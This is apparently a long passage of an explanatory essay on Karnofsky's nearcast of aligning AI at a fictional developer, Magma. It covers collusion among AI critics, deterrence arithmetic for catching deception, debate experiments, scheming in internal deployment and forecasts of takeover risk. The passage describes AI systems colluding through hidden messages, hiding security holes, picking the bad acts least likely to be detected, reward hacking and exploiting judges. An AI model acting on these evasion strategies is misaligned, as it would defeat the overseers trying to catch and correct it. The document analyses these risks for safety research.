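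The other danger is *collusion*. Suppose Alex proposes a plan that would quietly disempower humanity, and Magma asks several AI critics to review it. A critic capable enough to detect the danger may also recognize that the AI systems left in charge could reward it for not reporting the problem. Critics that don't recognize this possible reward may also miss the danger. The systems might coordinate through hidden messages, or without communicating if they all aim to increase the reward that AI systems in general receive.

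Whether this works depends partly on the systems' goals. A system with what Karnofsky calls an *indexical* goal, such as controlling a large number of paperclips itself, gains nothing from a takeover that leaves another system in control. But a system that wants the world to contain many paperclips may accept its own shutdown to help a successor make them. Karnofsky thinks collusion is less likely if most systems have indexical goals, though nobody knew whether they would.

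His main countermeasure is for Magma to vary the critics, which it can do by giving them different information, different amounts of computing power and different penalties for false alarms and missed problems. To see why this might help, suppose each of ten critics has an 80% chance of joining a conspiracy. If they are near-copies that all decide alike, the conspiracy holds 80% of the time, but if they decide independently, it holds only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Real systems would fall somewhere in between, particularly if one company trained them all on similar data. A single honest critic would also help only if Magma believed it over the other nine.

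Lifland and Siegmann suggest making the critics compete for a fixed reward. If each critic's share is the number of flaws it finds divided by the number that all critics find, a critic that reports flaws while the others stay silent can take the whole reward. This discourages silence, but it also rewards critics for inventing flaws, so Magma again has to judge which criticisms are real. The scheme also helps little if the critics expect a far larger reward after a takeover.

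Karnofsky expected checks and balances to do some good even if the systems were colluding. Systems that earn rewards for finding security holes would probably report some real ones while hiding the most important ones. He worried more that collusion might appear only after many successful rounds, when the systems had become more capable and Magma had come to rely on them.

### Whether a small chance of detection deters deception

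Karnofsky argues that Magma's checks don't have to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile for an AI system to deceive its supervisors. Lifland and Siegmann aren't convinced that this is enough by itself, because supervisors also accuse honest systems by mistake.

Suppose that a bad act earns a reward of 1 if Magma doesn't detect it, that any act Magma flags as bad loses R, and that doing nothing earns 0. If Magma detects a proportion *q* of bad acts, the expected reward from one is:

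(1 − *q*) − *q*R

This is negative only if R is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. The penalty has to be above 1 if the detection rate is 50%, and above 19 if the rate is 5%. So even a low chance of detection can deter bad acts if the penalty is large enough.

Suppose that a good act also earns 1, but Magma wrongly flags a proportion *f* of good acts. The expected reward from a good act is (1 − *f*) − *f*R, which is positive only if *f* is less than 1/(1 + R). With a penalty of 19, the false-alarm rate has to be below 5%. Otherwise, Alex does best by doing nothing, which makes it safe but useless. In general, if the penalty is large enough to deter bad acts, a good act has a positive expected reward only if *f* is less than *q*.

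To meet this condition, Magma only has to flag bad acts more often than good ones, but it needs to know both rates quite accurately to choose the right penalty. If it detects 5% of bad acts and wrongly flags 4% of good ones, for example, the penalty has to lie between 19 and 24. Lifland and Siegmann give the example of supervisors who believe they catch half of some class of bad acts when they really catch 5%. Those supervisors might think a penalty of 2 was more than enough, but the expected reward from cheating would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. A capable system would also choose the bad acts that Magma is least likely to detect, so the average detection rate could be badly misleading.

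The calculation also assumes that Alex cares about reward. If training has left it with some other aim, the size of the penalty may not matter to it in this way. A successful takeover would also be worth far more than 1. If it were worth 1,000, Magma would need a penalty above 19,000 at a 5% detection rate, and could wrongly flag no more than about one good act in 19,000.

Lifland and Siegmann therefore seem right that a small chance of detection isn't enough to deter the deception that matters most. Karnofsky's position is stronger if the purpose of catching a system is to learn something. If Alex commits 100 bad acts and Magma has an independent 5% chance of detecting each, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. One confirmed case could persuade Magma to stop. But Magma would have to distinguish that case from false alarms, and the high chance of detection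 doesn't apply to a system that waits and acts once.

### What experiments on debate have found

Lifland and Siegmann were also more pessimistic than Karnofsky about debate. The original theoretical case for it assumed a judge who reasons perfectly, debates between humans don't reliably favour the truth, and the early experiments didn't reassure them. Researchers have since run larger and better-controlled experiments, but the results depend heavily on who is judging.

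For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. In the basic experiment, each judge read one short debate in which one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true claim and another defended the false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser instead argued for one of the claims, which might be the false one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

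This is encouraging for Karnofsky, because the judges were not experts and many had to change their minds. But they were choosing between two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If their errors were equally common in both directions, Magma would have a detection rate of about 58% and a false-alarm rate of about 42%. By the earlier calculation, the penalty would have to lie between roughly 0.7 and 1.4. The debaters also argued about scientific facts, and nobody had trained them to win. A dispute over whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers could be much harder to judge.

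Debate helped AI judges less consistently. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. This matters for Magma, which would want AI systems to do most of the judging because human judges are slow.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains more specifically when debate helps. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 abstract visual puzzles. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer unopposed. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, raising a combined measure of how well the judge recognised right and wrong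 answers by about 14 to 16 points under the main instructions. It made no difference in the other two.

In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique achieved most of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

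Judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the deterrence calculation, this is the kind of improvement Magma needs, because detection went up without a matching rise in false alarms. However, the researchers chose problems whose answers a computer could check. Magma would most need debate for problems where no such check exists, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to them.

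A critic that exposes a flaw in Alex's plan helps Magma only if the judge recognises the flaw, and persuasion is one reason the judge might not. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage even when the correct answer is known. It also cites evidence that trained courtroom judges make errors in statistical reasoning and are swayed by irrelevant starting figures.

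Some evidence supports Karnofsky's suggestion of using varied supervisors, at least when the supervisors are human. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes, weighting some more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of their methods of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This pattern reversed with a more diverse panel. Adding more copies of the same judge could therefore make Magma's supervision worse.

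Researchers have also begun training models with debate, which is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with a standard method in which AI feedback supplies the rewards. But they also cite another 2026 experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning while the debaters learned to exploit the judge. This is a small version of the training game, which debate is meant to prevent.

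How well any of this works also depends on how much stronger the system is than its supervisor. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested four kinds of oversight as games between models of differing strength. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Karnofsky advised advancing in small steps, so that Magma never has to supervise an untrusted system with a vastly weaker one. He found it plausible that Magma could always do this, even in a very fast takeoff, for example by running a powerful new algorithm on much less computing power. But small steps take time and could use up Magma's lead.

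## Working through when to deploy and how to deal with other actors

Magma can't spend as long as it likes on precautions, because another developer may release a dangerous system in the meantime. Karnofsky described this as a choice between *action risk*, the danger that Magma's own AI is misaligned and causes a catastrophe, and *inaction risk*, the danger that Magma holds back and somebody less careful causes one. In September 2022 he used the same nearcast to work out how Magma should handle both, and how it should deal with rivals, governments and IAIA.

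### Action risk and inaction risk

Karnofsky thinks free access to the internet could be enough for a very capable misaligned system to exploit security holes, run enough copies of itself to rival the human population, and manipulate people into helping it. But the danger remains even if Magma refuses to build such a system, because a company that goes ahead when Magma won't is probably less careful.

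Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, compares developing transformative AI to a race in which a single mine can endanger every runner. Cautious developers have to go slowly enough to avoid the mines, but fast enough that careless ones don't overtake them. If cautious developers gave up AI, the careless ones would probably end up with the strongest systems. Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers will always have enough power between them to contain the rest, either by stopping careless developers from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from doing catastrophic damage.

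Good alignment methods alone wouldn't make the race safe. Even if a safe system took only about 10% more effort to build than a dangerous one, Karnofsky would find the situation nerve-racking, because so many developers might skip the extra work. Commercial pressure wouldn't necessarily correct this, since a product can be safe enough to sell and still carry a risk of catastrophe.

Much of Magma's decision is about when to deploy. If another month of testing would cut the chance that its system causes a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, but raise the chance that a rival causes one by half a percentage point, Magma should wait. In practice, it would not have good estimates of either change. Later, each month of testing will probably reduce risk less and rivals will be closer, so at some point waiting will add more risk than it removes. Magma's lead of 6 to 24 months favours waiting at first, because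 the risk from rivals is still low.

### What IAIA could do

IAIA stands for International AI Agency, a name inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Karnofsky leaves its legal form open. It could be a private nonprofit that monitors companies with their permission, or an international agency with treaty powers to demand access.

For most of the analysis, he assumes that IAIA has no formal rules for what to do when a particular event occurs. It relies mainly on informal legitimacy, having attracted leading experts and a common view that governments should follow its recommendations by default. Legislation could speed up government action, for example if the US Congress authorised the executive branch in advance to act on IAIA's advice. A nonprofit might also have some leverage if suppliers of computing power favoured the developers it endorsed.

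This flexibility suits a situation that nobody can predict in detail, but legitimacy takes time to earn. If somebody founded IAIA when Magma was a year away from transformative AI, the agency would have no record of good advice. Its first important recommendation might be that a powerful government shut down one of its country's most valuable companies, and informal authority would probably have the least influence in such a case.

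### Before a safe transformative system exists

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases with fuzzy boundaries. In the first, Magma has no system that is both transformative and reliably aligned. It may not have built a transformative system yet, or it may have one that it doesn't trust enough to deploy. Magma's main task in this phase is alignment.

Magma also needs very strong security. It has to stop outsiders from stealing its models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run a copy fairly cheaply. The thieves might be state hackers, and most companies don't prepare for attackers with those resources. Magma has to keep its own untrusted systems from escaping as well.

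Deals with rivals could give Magma more time. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would both prefer to move slowly, but each fears that the other will get there first and be less careful. A merger or an agreement to share safety research might let both slow down, if they could do so without breaking antitrust law. He expected such deals to become easier once Magma was clearly ahead, because in 2022 companies seemed to have very different ideas about which of them would matter in the long run.

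Such a deal appeals only to a rival that already wants to slow down. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky strongly rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, Magma may first have to convince its rivals of the danger.

This makes what Karnofsky calls *public goods* more important. They include methods for reducing the risk and evidence about its size, such as a demonstration that a model manipulates its supervisors. IAIA can distribute both, help companies negotiate and track how close each project is to transformative AI. It can also press companies to take precautions, first through discussion and endorsements and then, if necessary, by recommending penalties or closure.

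Magma shouldn't share everything, though. It could publish a method for detecting deception, but the weights of a powerful unaligned model would be disastrous if careless developers got them. Other information is harder to classify. A demonstration that a model can break into secure networks is useful evidence of danger, but it may also encourage others to build such a model. Karnofsky would sometimes share such information only with cautious developers, and he leaves open who counts as cautious. If Magma decides, it has a commercial reason to classify its strongest competitors as careless.

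### When safe systems become available

In the second phase, Magma is confident that some of its systems are very powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but other actors may still deploy misaligned systems. Magma now has a reason to hurry, because its systems can reduce inaction risk.

Safe systems could find and repair security holes before a misaligned system exploits them, or search for signs that one is already active. If safe systems are working throughout the economy, a misaligned one will have more trouble earning money and gaining influence. Magma can also use its systems for alignment research and share the results. IAIA might then require other developers' systems to do as well on alignment tests as they would if trained with the best known methods.

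AI could also make agreements between developers easier to enforce. Karnofsky suggests it might help design monitoring that detects risky behaviour while protecting trade secrets and privacy as far as possible. Magma and IAIA might offer some products only to states that accept such monitoring.

Karnofsky hopes for a cycle in which people widely adopt safe systems because they trust them, and the resulting money and research help Magma build the next generation before careless developers catch up. For this to work, the safe systems and the people behind them must together be at least as powerful as the less safe systems. Karnofsky calls this a moving target and thinks the cycle could repeat many times.

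An aligned system can still do great harm if its user wants it to. Magma could reduce misuse by selling mainly in places with good oversight and governments that won't use AI for totalitarian ends. It could also train its systems to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. Research on clean energy, for instance, might also help someone design a weapon. Karnofsky suspected that others could remove such refusals fairly easily with further training, and he considered the whole subject underexplored.

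All these uses depend on Magma being right that its systems are safe. If it is wrong, it will have asked a misaligned system to inspect the world's computer networks and help design its own successors. Magma also has to establish safety again for each new generation, because measures that make one system safe in one setting may fail on a more capable system. Karnofsky avoids talking about "solving" the alignment problem for this reason.

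### Drastic measures

The cycle could break down. Alignment might become too hard as systems improve, or careless developers might invest more and pull ahead. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe even if safe ones had several times their resources.

Karnofsky thinks drastic government measures could be justified if dangerous deployments must be stopped worldwide and milder measures can't stop them. This could happen in either of the first two phases. IAIA would then recommend that governments suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and credible threats of military force. If IAIA had the authority, it might order them to.

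His precedents are the restrictions on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. These show that governments can restrict dangerous technologies, but several states built nuclear weapons anyway, and the treaties took years to negotiate, while Magma's lead may be only six months.

Asking governments for help could also backfire. A government that learns how powerful AI is about to become may decide to deploy it before its rivals do. Karnofsky therefore wants whoever approaches a government to understand it and, ideally, to already have a strong relationship with it.

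His most extreme option is for Magma to deploy a system that has a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because others are about to deploy more dangerous systems. He calls this a true last resort. He wants a high bar for it because developers will naturally be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they go first.

### When the risk of misalignment is low

The third phase begins when there is very little risk that anyone will deploy misaligned AI. By then the world may be very unfamiliar, and the main dangers come from people who use obedient systems to seize power or make a bad form of government permanent.

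Karnofsky suggests that if several groups have a credible chance of dominating the world, Magma might help a beneficial coalition win while IAIA tries to broker a peaceful compromise. If governments still mostly respect one another's borders, he would rather see AI used to make people more capable and more concerned for the good of all beings. In general, he wants to leave existing governments in place and let the world as a whole decide how to improve them.

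Karnofsky's assumption that Magma and IAIA do what is best, and don't just intend to, matters a great deal here. Without it, a private company that helps choose the winner of a struggle for world power would be one of the dangers.

Trust between Magma and IAIA could also fail much earlier. Karnofsky acknowledges that Magma might then have to rely on steps it can take without IAIA's cooperation, and that IAIA might treat Magma as an adversary. Such a breakdown would be especially awkward in the second phase, when IAIA may depend on Magma's AI to monitor developers, presumably including Magma itself.

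### How inaction risk can justify racing

Almost any developer can argue that it should go ahead because somebody worse will otherwise do so. The argument requires more than a safer system, however. Let *a* be the chance that Magma's system causes a catastrophe, *b* the chance that others cause one if Magma holds back, and *c* the chance that others cause one even if Magma deploys without disaster. If Magma deploys, the total risk is:

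*a* + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is lower than *b* only if *a* is less than (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Suppose *b* is 30% and Magma's defensive work would reduce the risk from others, *c*, to 20%. Magma should deploy only if its own system has less than a 12.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A 25% chance would be too high, even though it is below 30%. If Magma's deployment does nothing to restrain others, *c* equals *b*, and deploying can only add to the risk.

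The argument becomes more dangerous when several developers use it. If three companies each put the risk from their own system at 10% and the risk from the others at 30%, each concludes that it should go first. If each system actually has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Each company's rush to deploy is also part of the inaction risk that the other two cite.

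Similar reasoning has since affected the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the policy's 2026 revision. According to GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version recommends safeguards for the whole industry but doesn't commit Anthropic to adopting all of them alone.

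In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast" to upset some people. He noted that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. A commenter found it odd to read an earlier promise to delay "if needed" as applying only if others delayed too.

The change has some merit, because a company that stops alone may give up its lead to someone less careful. GovAI also reports the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model was dangerously capable, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. But if every developer waits for the others to accept strict limits, nobody will accept them. A conditional promise is more useful if it specifies what the company will do once others agree and how everyone can check that it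 has been done.

### Agreeing to deploy the best-aligned system

Lifland and Siegmann proposed a more cooperative plan. Magma would help other trusted, cautious developers align their systems, and the leading companies would agree to deploy whichever system was best aligned, no matter who built it. They illustrated the case for this with a toy model.

Each company's system has an alignment score *x*, and a future shaped by that system has a value of *x*². The square means that improvements matter more at higher levels of alignment. Magma has spent more on safety, so its score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, while its rival's lies between 0.25 and 1.25. The expected value of the rival's system is the average of *x*² over its range:

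∫ *x*² d*x* from 0.25 to 1.25 = (1.25³ − 0.25³)/3 ≈ 0.646

The same calculation gives about 1.083 for Magma's system, so before any tests Magma should prefer its own.

Magma then runs a test that halves its uncertainty to a range 0.5 wide, centred on a new estimate *t*. The expected value of Magma's system becomes *t*² + 1/48, which equals the rival's 0.646 when *t* is √0.625, or about 0.79. Below that threshold, Magma prefers the rival's system. Lifland and Siegmann assume that *t* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the chance of this is about 29%. They give a threshold of 0.798 and a probability of 30%, a small error that doesn't affect the argument.

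The model has a larger inconsistency. If *t* can be as low as 0.5 or as high as 1.5, the score could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 1.75, although Magma began by ruling out anything below 0.5 or above 1.5. A simple fix is to have the test reveal whether the score is in the lower or upper half of the original range. If it is in the lower half, Magma's system has an expected value of about 0.583, less than the rival's. Magma would then prefer the rival's system half the time.

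If Magma always deploys its own system, the expected value is 1.083. Switching to the rival's system after a bad test result raises this to about 1.115, a gain of only 3%, because the untested rival system is slightly better than a Magma system that has tested badly. If the rival's system takes a similar test and the companies deploy whichever does better, the value rises to about 1.193, a gain of 10%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from testing both systems, which Magma can't do without the rival's cooperation.

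These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes the two scores are independent. Systems that different companies train in similar ways may have the same flaws, in which case switching would help less. Handing over may also take time, or require Magma to trust a test the rival ran.

In the model, the companies still have a reason to make an agreement before they know the test results. Either system might turn out to be better, so both companies can gain from a deal that also gives the loser a share of the profits. Afterwards, the company with the worse system may lose by accepting, and the winner has less reason to share. Lifland and Siegmann also expect decision-makers to find the prestige of deployment hard to resist, and suggest making restraint more prestigious.

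They did not think such agreements would be easy. They guessed very roughly that, even in the best 0.5–10% of scenarios, helping other developers and reaching an agreement could take 1 to 36 months. The upper end is longer than Magma's entire lead. They also warned that the plan might be infeasible if it made several careless developers much more likely to speed up.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a related promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that is generally as capable as people. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

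This differs from what the toy model recommends, because OpenAI would step aside if a responsible rival was closer to AGI, not if tests had found the rival's system to be better aligned. The charter also left the details to case-by-case agreements. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's new statement of principles doesn't mention stepping aside. A company can drop such a promise before anyone relies on it, so the promise gives its rivals little reason to slow down.

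### Risk before public release

A developer that holds a system back from the public can still use it on its own work, long before any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it.

Companies have strong reasons to do this. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a system that can do their work is very valuable inside an AI company. It may also help the leading company extend its lead. Stix and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

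Internal use can create action risk without any public release. Stix and colleagues worry about *scheming* systems, which covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. If Magma unknowingly used such a system for AI research, the system could gain access to more computing power and influence how Magma trained its successors. It might also replace some of the safety researchers who were supposed to detect it. They also worry that rapid internal progress could give a company enormous power before the public or government noticed.

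In Karnofsky's first phase, before release, Magma has to contain untrusted systems, and IAIA watches for AI that speeds up AI development. But he also expects Magma to use AI for security and to have AI systems check one another during this phase, so Magma may have to give important jobs to systems before it is confident that they are aligned.

Magma would do better to treat deployment as a series of permissions. It might first run a system in isolation, then let a few researchers ask it questions, and later let it write code that people check. Letting the system run experiments unsupervised would be a much larger step, and might be riskier than releasing a restricted version to the public. Each step has its own action risk, so Magma needs to test the system before granting the next permission.

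Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test systems for scheming before using them internally and limit which staff can use them and for what. They also recommend that companies create a technical team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it. Before internal use begins, they want companies to share information about the systems' capabilities and safeguards with selected staff and government agencies.

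Agreements between developers need to cover internal use as well. Suppose Magma and a rival both promise not to release a new model for a year, but the rival uses its model to automate research. The rival may be progressing faster than ever while appearing to wait, so Magma could keep its promise and lose its lead without knowing it. In a review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, Stix and colleagues found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Developers who want to slow down together would have to agree in advance on what the word covers and let somebody inspect what they do internally.

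## Estimating whether the plan would succeed

After working out what Magma should do, a nearcaster estimates how likely the plan is to work. This estimate is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, conditional on all of the nearcast's assumptions. The real-world chance also depends on how probable the nearcast is, so a 25% chance for Magma does not imply a 25% chance for the real world.

To estimate the plan's chance of success, a forecaster lists the ways it could succeed or fail, gives each a probability and combines them. The way the probabilities combine can matter more than their individual values. Karnofsky suspects that people disagree about alignment partly because some think disaster would require many things to all go wrong, while others think success would require many things to all go right. Suppose five safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of working. If any one of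 them is enough, the chance of success is about 97%, but if all five are necessary, it is about 3%.

Nate Soares takes the second view in *A central AI alignment problem*, expecting success to require clearing technical, political and moral hurdles. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. Karnofsky thinks neither view is clearly right, because he can imagine single discoveries that would make him very optimistic or very pessimistic.

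### The factors that matter most to Karnofsky

Three uncertainties seemed especially important to Karnofsky: how cautious the key developers are, whether AI makes big, fast jumps in capability, and whether AI systems can keep one another in check.

An incautious company might spend little on security because its current systems don't seem dangerous enough to need it. One of those systems could then escape and create security holes for more advanced systems to use later. Caution also has to start early, since AI can't speed up every precaution equally. Developing a secure operating system, for example, could take much longer than patching a known hole. Karnofsky thought a few serious accidents, short of a catastrophe, might make companies and regulators far more careful.

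Karnofsky would expect almost none of Magma's measures to work if AI systems rapidly became much more capable than their supervisors. For example, a system might suggest security improvements that looked sensible but contained new holes. His impression is that the most confident pessimists usually picture this kind of rapid jump in capability, while optimists picture a series of small steps in which trusted systems help to align slightly stronger ones.

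Without such a jump, Karnofsky thinks much depends on whether AI systems collude and whether people can settle disputes between those systems. Even if these checks work, they may do so only while supervisors and systems remain evenly matched. He hopes AI will eventually help build systems that are safe without this balance, because otherwise each new generation of systems brings a new chance of failure.

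He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover in this nearcast below 10% or above 90%. There were few leading companies, and all of them might invest heavily in safety and accept long delays. But a single careless company might undo this, and a large gap in capability could defeat even careful companies.

This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't refute the people it criticises. Someone who is 97% sure that capabilities will jump, and agrees that a jump would almost certainly be fatal, has good reason to give an estimate above 90%. Karnofsky's disagreement with that person is about how sure anyone can be of the jump.

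### Lifland's and Siegmann's forecasts

Lifland and Siegmann each estimated the chance that Magma avoids an *existential catastrophe* caused by AI, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of most of the future's value. Lifland's estimate was 25%, with a range of 10% to 50%, and Siegmann's was 56%, with a range of 42% to 78%. Each range is the forecaster's 90% interval for what their own estimate would be after a few months of full-time thought.

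Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an *ambitiously value-aligned* system, one that would create a flourishing future even if people gave it full control. He divided his 25% among four ways of getting there:

- Unforeseen conceptual or theoretical insights: 10%.
- Something like *agent foundations*, the attempt to work out a basic theory of how goal-directed systems reason: 5%.
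- A "hacky" solution that turns out to work fully, such as debate with some adversarial training and limited tools for reading the model: 5%.
- AI systems that learn to read a model's internals well enough to find its representation of human values and make the model pursue them: 5%.

Adding the figures assumes that no two paths succeed together. This assumption matters little here, because the total would be about 23% if the paths were independent. Lifland expects strikingly little from existing methods used as they are. He thinks they are more likely to help by leading to theory. He and Siegmann compare this to the Wright brothers, who built a wind tunnel and tested their gliders as kites, but also worked hard to understand why aircraft go out of control.

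All the paths Lifland considers most promising rely heavily on help from AI. He thinks Magma might extend a period of low risk by up to a few years, long enough for AI to do the equivalent of thousands to millions of person-years of alignment research. He doubts Magma could hold off the danger for much longer, because he expects attack to be easier than defence. He guessed that Karnofsky's own estimate was about 50%.

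### What drives Siegmann's estimate

Siegmann assumed for simplicity that it is enough for AI systems to be *intent-aligned*, which roughly means that they try to do what their users want. She gave a 10% to 60% chance that Magma's systems would be intent-aligned without months of extra work. If they weren't, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants. She put its chance of then aligning the systems at 50% to 90% with the assistants' help and 10% without it.

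Let *d* be the chance of alignment by default and *s* the chance of success with assistants. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

*d* + (1 − *d*)(0.5*s* + 0.5 × 0.1)

The midpoints of both ranges give 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40, or 61%. Siegmann's figure is 56%, and the difference probably comes from how Guesstimate, the online tool she used to combine uncertain estimates, treats ranges. If each range is the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, which puts more weight on low values, the average for *d* falls to about 28%. The overall average is then 56%, and the interval is very close to hers.

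The table shows how the 61% changes when one input varies and the others stay the same. Siegmann gave single figures for the last two inputs, so their ranges are only illustrative.

| Input | Siegmann's figure | Range tried | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned by default | 10–60% | 10% to 60% | 46% to 76% |
| Success with useful assistants | 50–90% | 50% to 90% | 55% to 68% |
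| Useful assistants available | 50% | 25% to 75% | 51% to 71% |
| Success without assistants | 10% | 0% to 30% | 58% to 68% |

Siegmann gave ranges for two inputs, and alignment by default affects her estimate far more than the other. It also accounts for about half of her 56%, so in about half of the futures where Magma succeeds, Magma didn't need the special alignment work. The availability of assistants also affects the estimate a lot, but she entered it as exactly 50%. If she was unsure of that number, her final range should be wider.

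### How much extra effort would help

Lifland and Siegmann also asked how much difference the people working on AI risk make. They found it easier to imagine losing people than gaining them, so they estimated how the risk would change if half the field, weighted by talent, disappeared. For example, they would count a rise in risk from 20% to 25% as a relative change of (25 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 6.25%. This is the share of the chance of success that is lost, although they describe it as an increase in relative risk.

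Lifland estimated that losing half the field would lower the chance of success by 3% in relative terms, with a range of 0.5% to 10%. Siegmann estimated 0.4%, with a range of 0.1% to 2%. On their own forecasts for Magma, that loss would lower the chance from 25% to 24.25% for Lifland, and from 56% to about 55.8% for Siegmann.

Lifland saw a 75% risk of catastrophe but expected little from the people trying to prevent it, because success depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Suppose that alignment is easy enough for a small field to solve in 24% of cases and too hard for even a large one in 74%. The size of the field then decides the outcome in only the remaining 2%, so halving or doubling it changes the risk by at most two percentage points.

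A small effect can still justify the work. If half the field were 150 people, Lifland's loss of 0.75 percentage points would be 0.005 points, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, per person. While working on the forecast, Lifland became somewhat more optimistic about extra effort because he came to think that many alignment researchers in the final period could affect how well Magma used AI to align stronger systems.

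### Succeeding with modest effort and luck

Karnofsky's earlier success stories relied on a leading company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. *Success without dignity*, published in March 2023, makes less optimistic assumptions: essentially no growth in the field concerned with existential risk from misaligned AI, and no very surprising research from it. Karnofsky still gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. The post is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who considers disaster close to certain and calls a civilisation more "dignified" the more seriously it tries to survive.

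The first step is to build AI that is safe and roughly as capable as people. Karnofsky thought this might be easy. A model that learns mainly by predicting human writing might acquire the ordinary idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little reinforcement learning might be enough to make it act on that idea. If the company ran basic audits, deceiving the supervisor might be too difficult for a system of only human ability. Companies might also invest in such checks for commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits. He noted that the most capable models of the time had received very little reinforcement learning, but he guessed that this would change for the worse.

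If safe systems are cheap to make, they could soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones. Karnofsky saw several ways to keep that advantage as AI became more powerful. Researchers might find an inexpensive alignment method that still works on stronger systems. Someone might demonstrate the danger so convincingly that governments impose standards and monitoring, with AI helping to make the case. Or AI might become so good at repairing security holes that people could contain even extremely capable systems. One decisive result might be enough, so safety research wouldn't have to keep up with AI progress forever.

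Karnofsky listed three common reasons for thinking this picture is hopeless. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. Human-level ability might be very hard to produce without ambitious, misaligned goals. A few misaligned systems could perhaps cause a catastrophe even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely.

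These estimates justify little optimism. If the three were independent and each just under 50% likely, the chance that none was true would be only a little above 12.5%. It would be higher if they tended to be true together. Either figure is enough to support "more than 10%", provided that Magma usually succeeds when none of the three is true.

Karnofsky also argued that "luck could be enough" should be the default view, because a takeover is a specific event and the assumption of modest effort doesn't make it certain. One commenter on *Success without dignity* accepted this only as a weak default. The commenter found it far-fetched that AI would go right just by luck, because the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media companies, have rarely shown much foresight about the consequences. This is a good reason to doubt that the future as a whole will go well, but it is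 weaker evidence about whether AI will take over, which was Karnofsky's subject.

Later comments were more hopeful. One commenter argued that researchers had underestimated how easily models learn human values from data, though another replied that a model may know in great detail what makes people happy and still not care about it, as in Cotra's training game.

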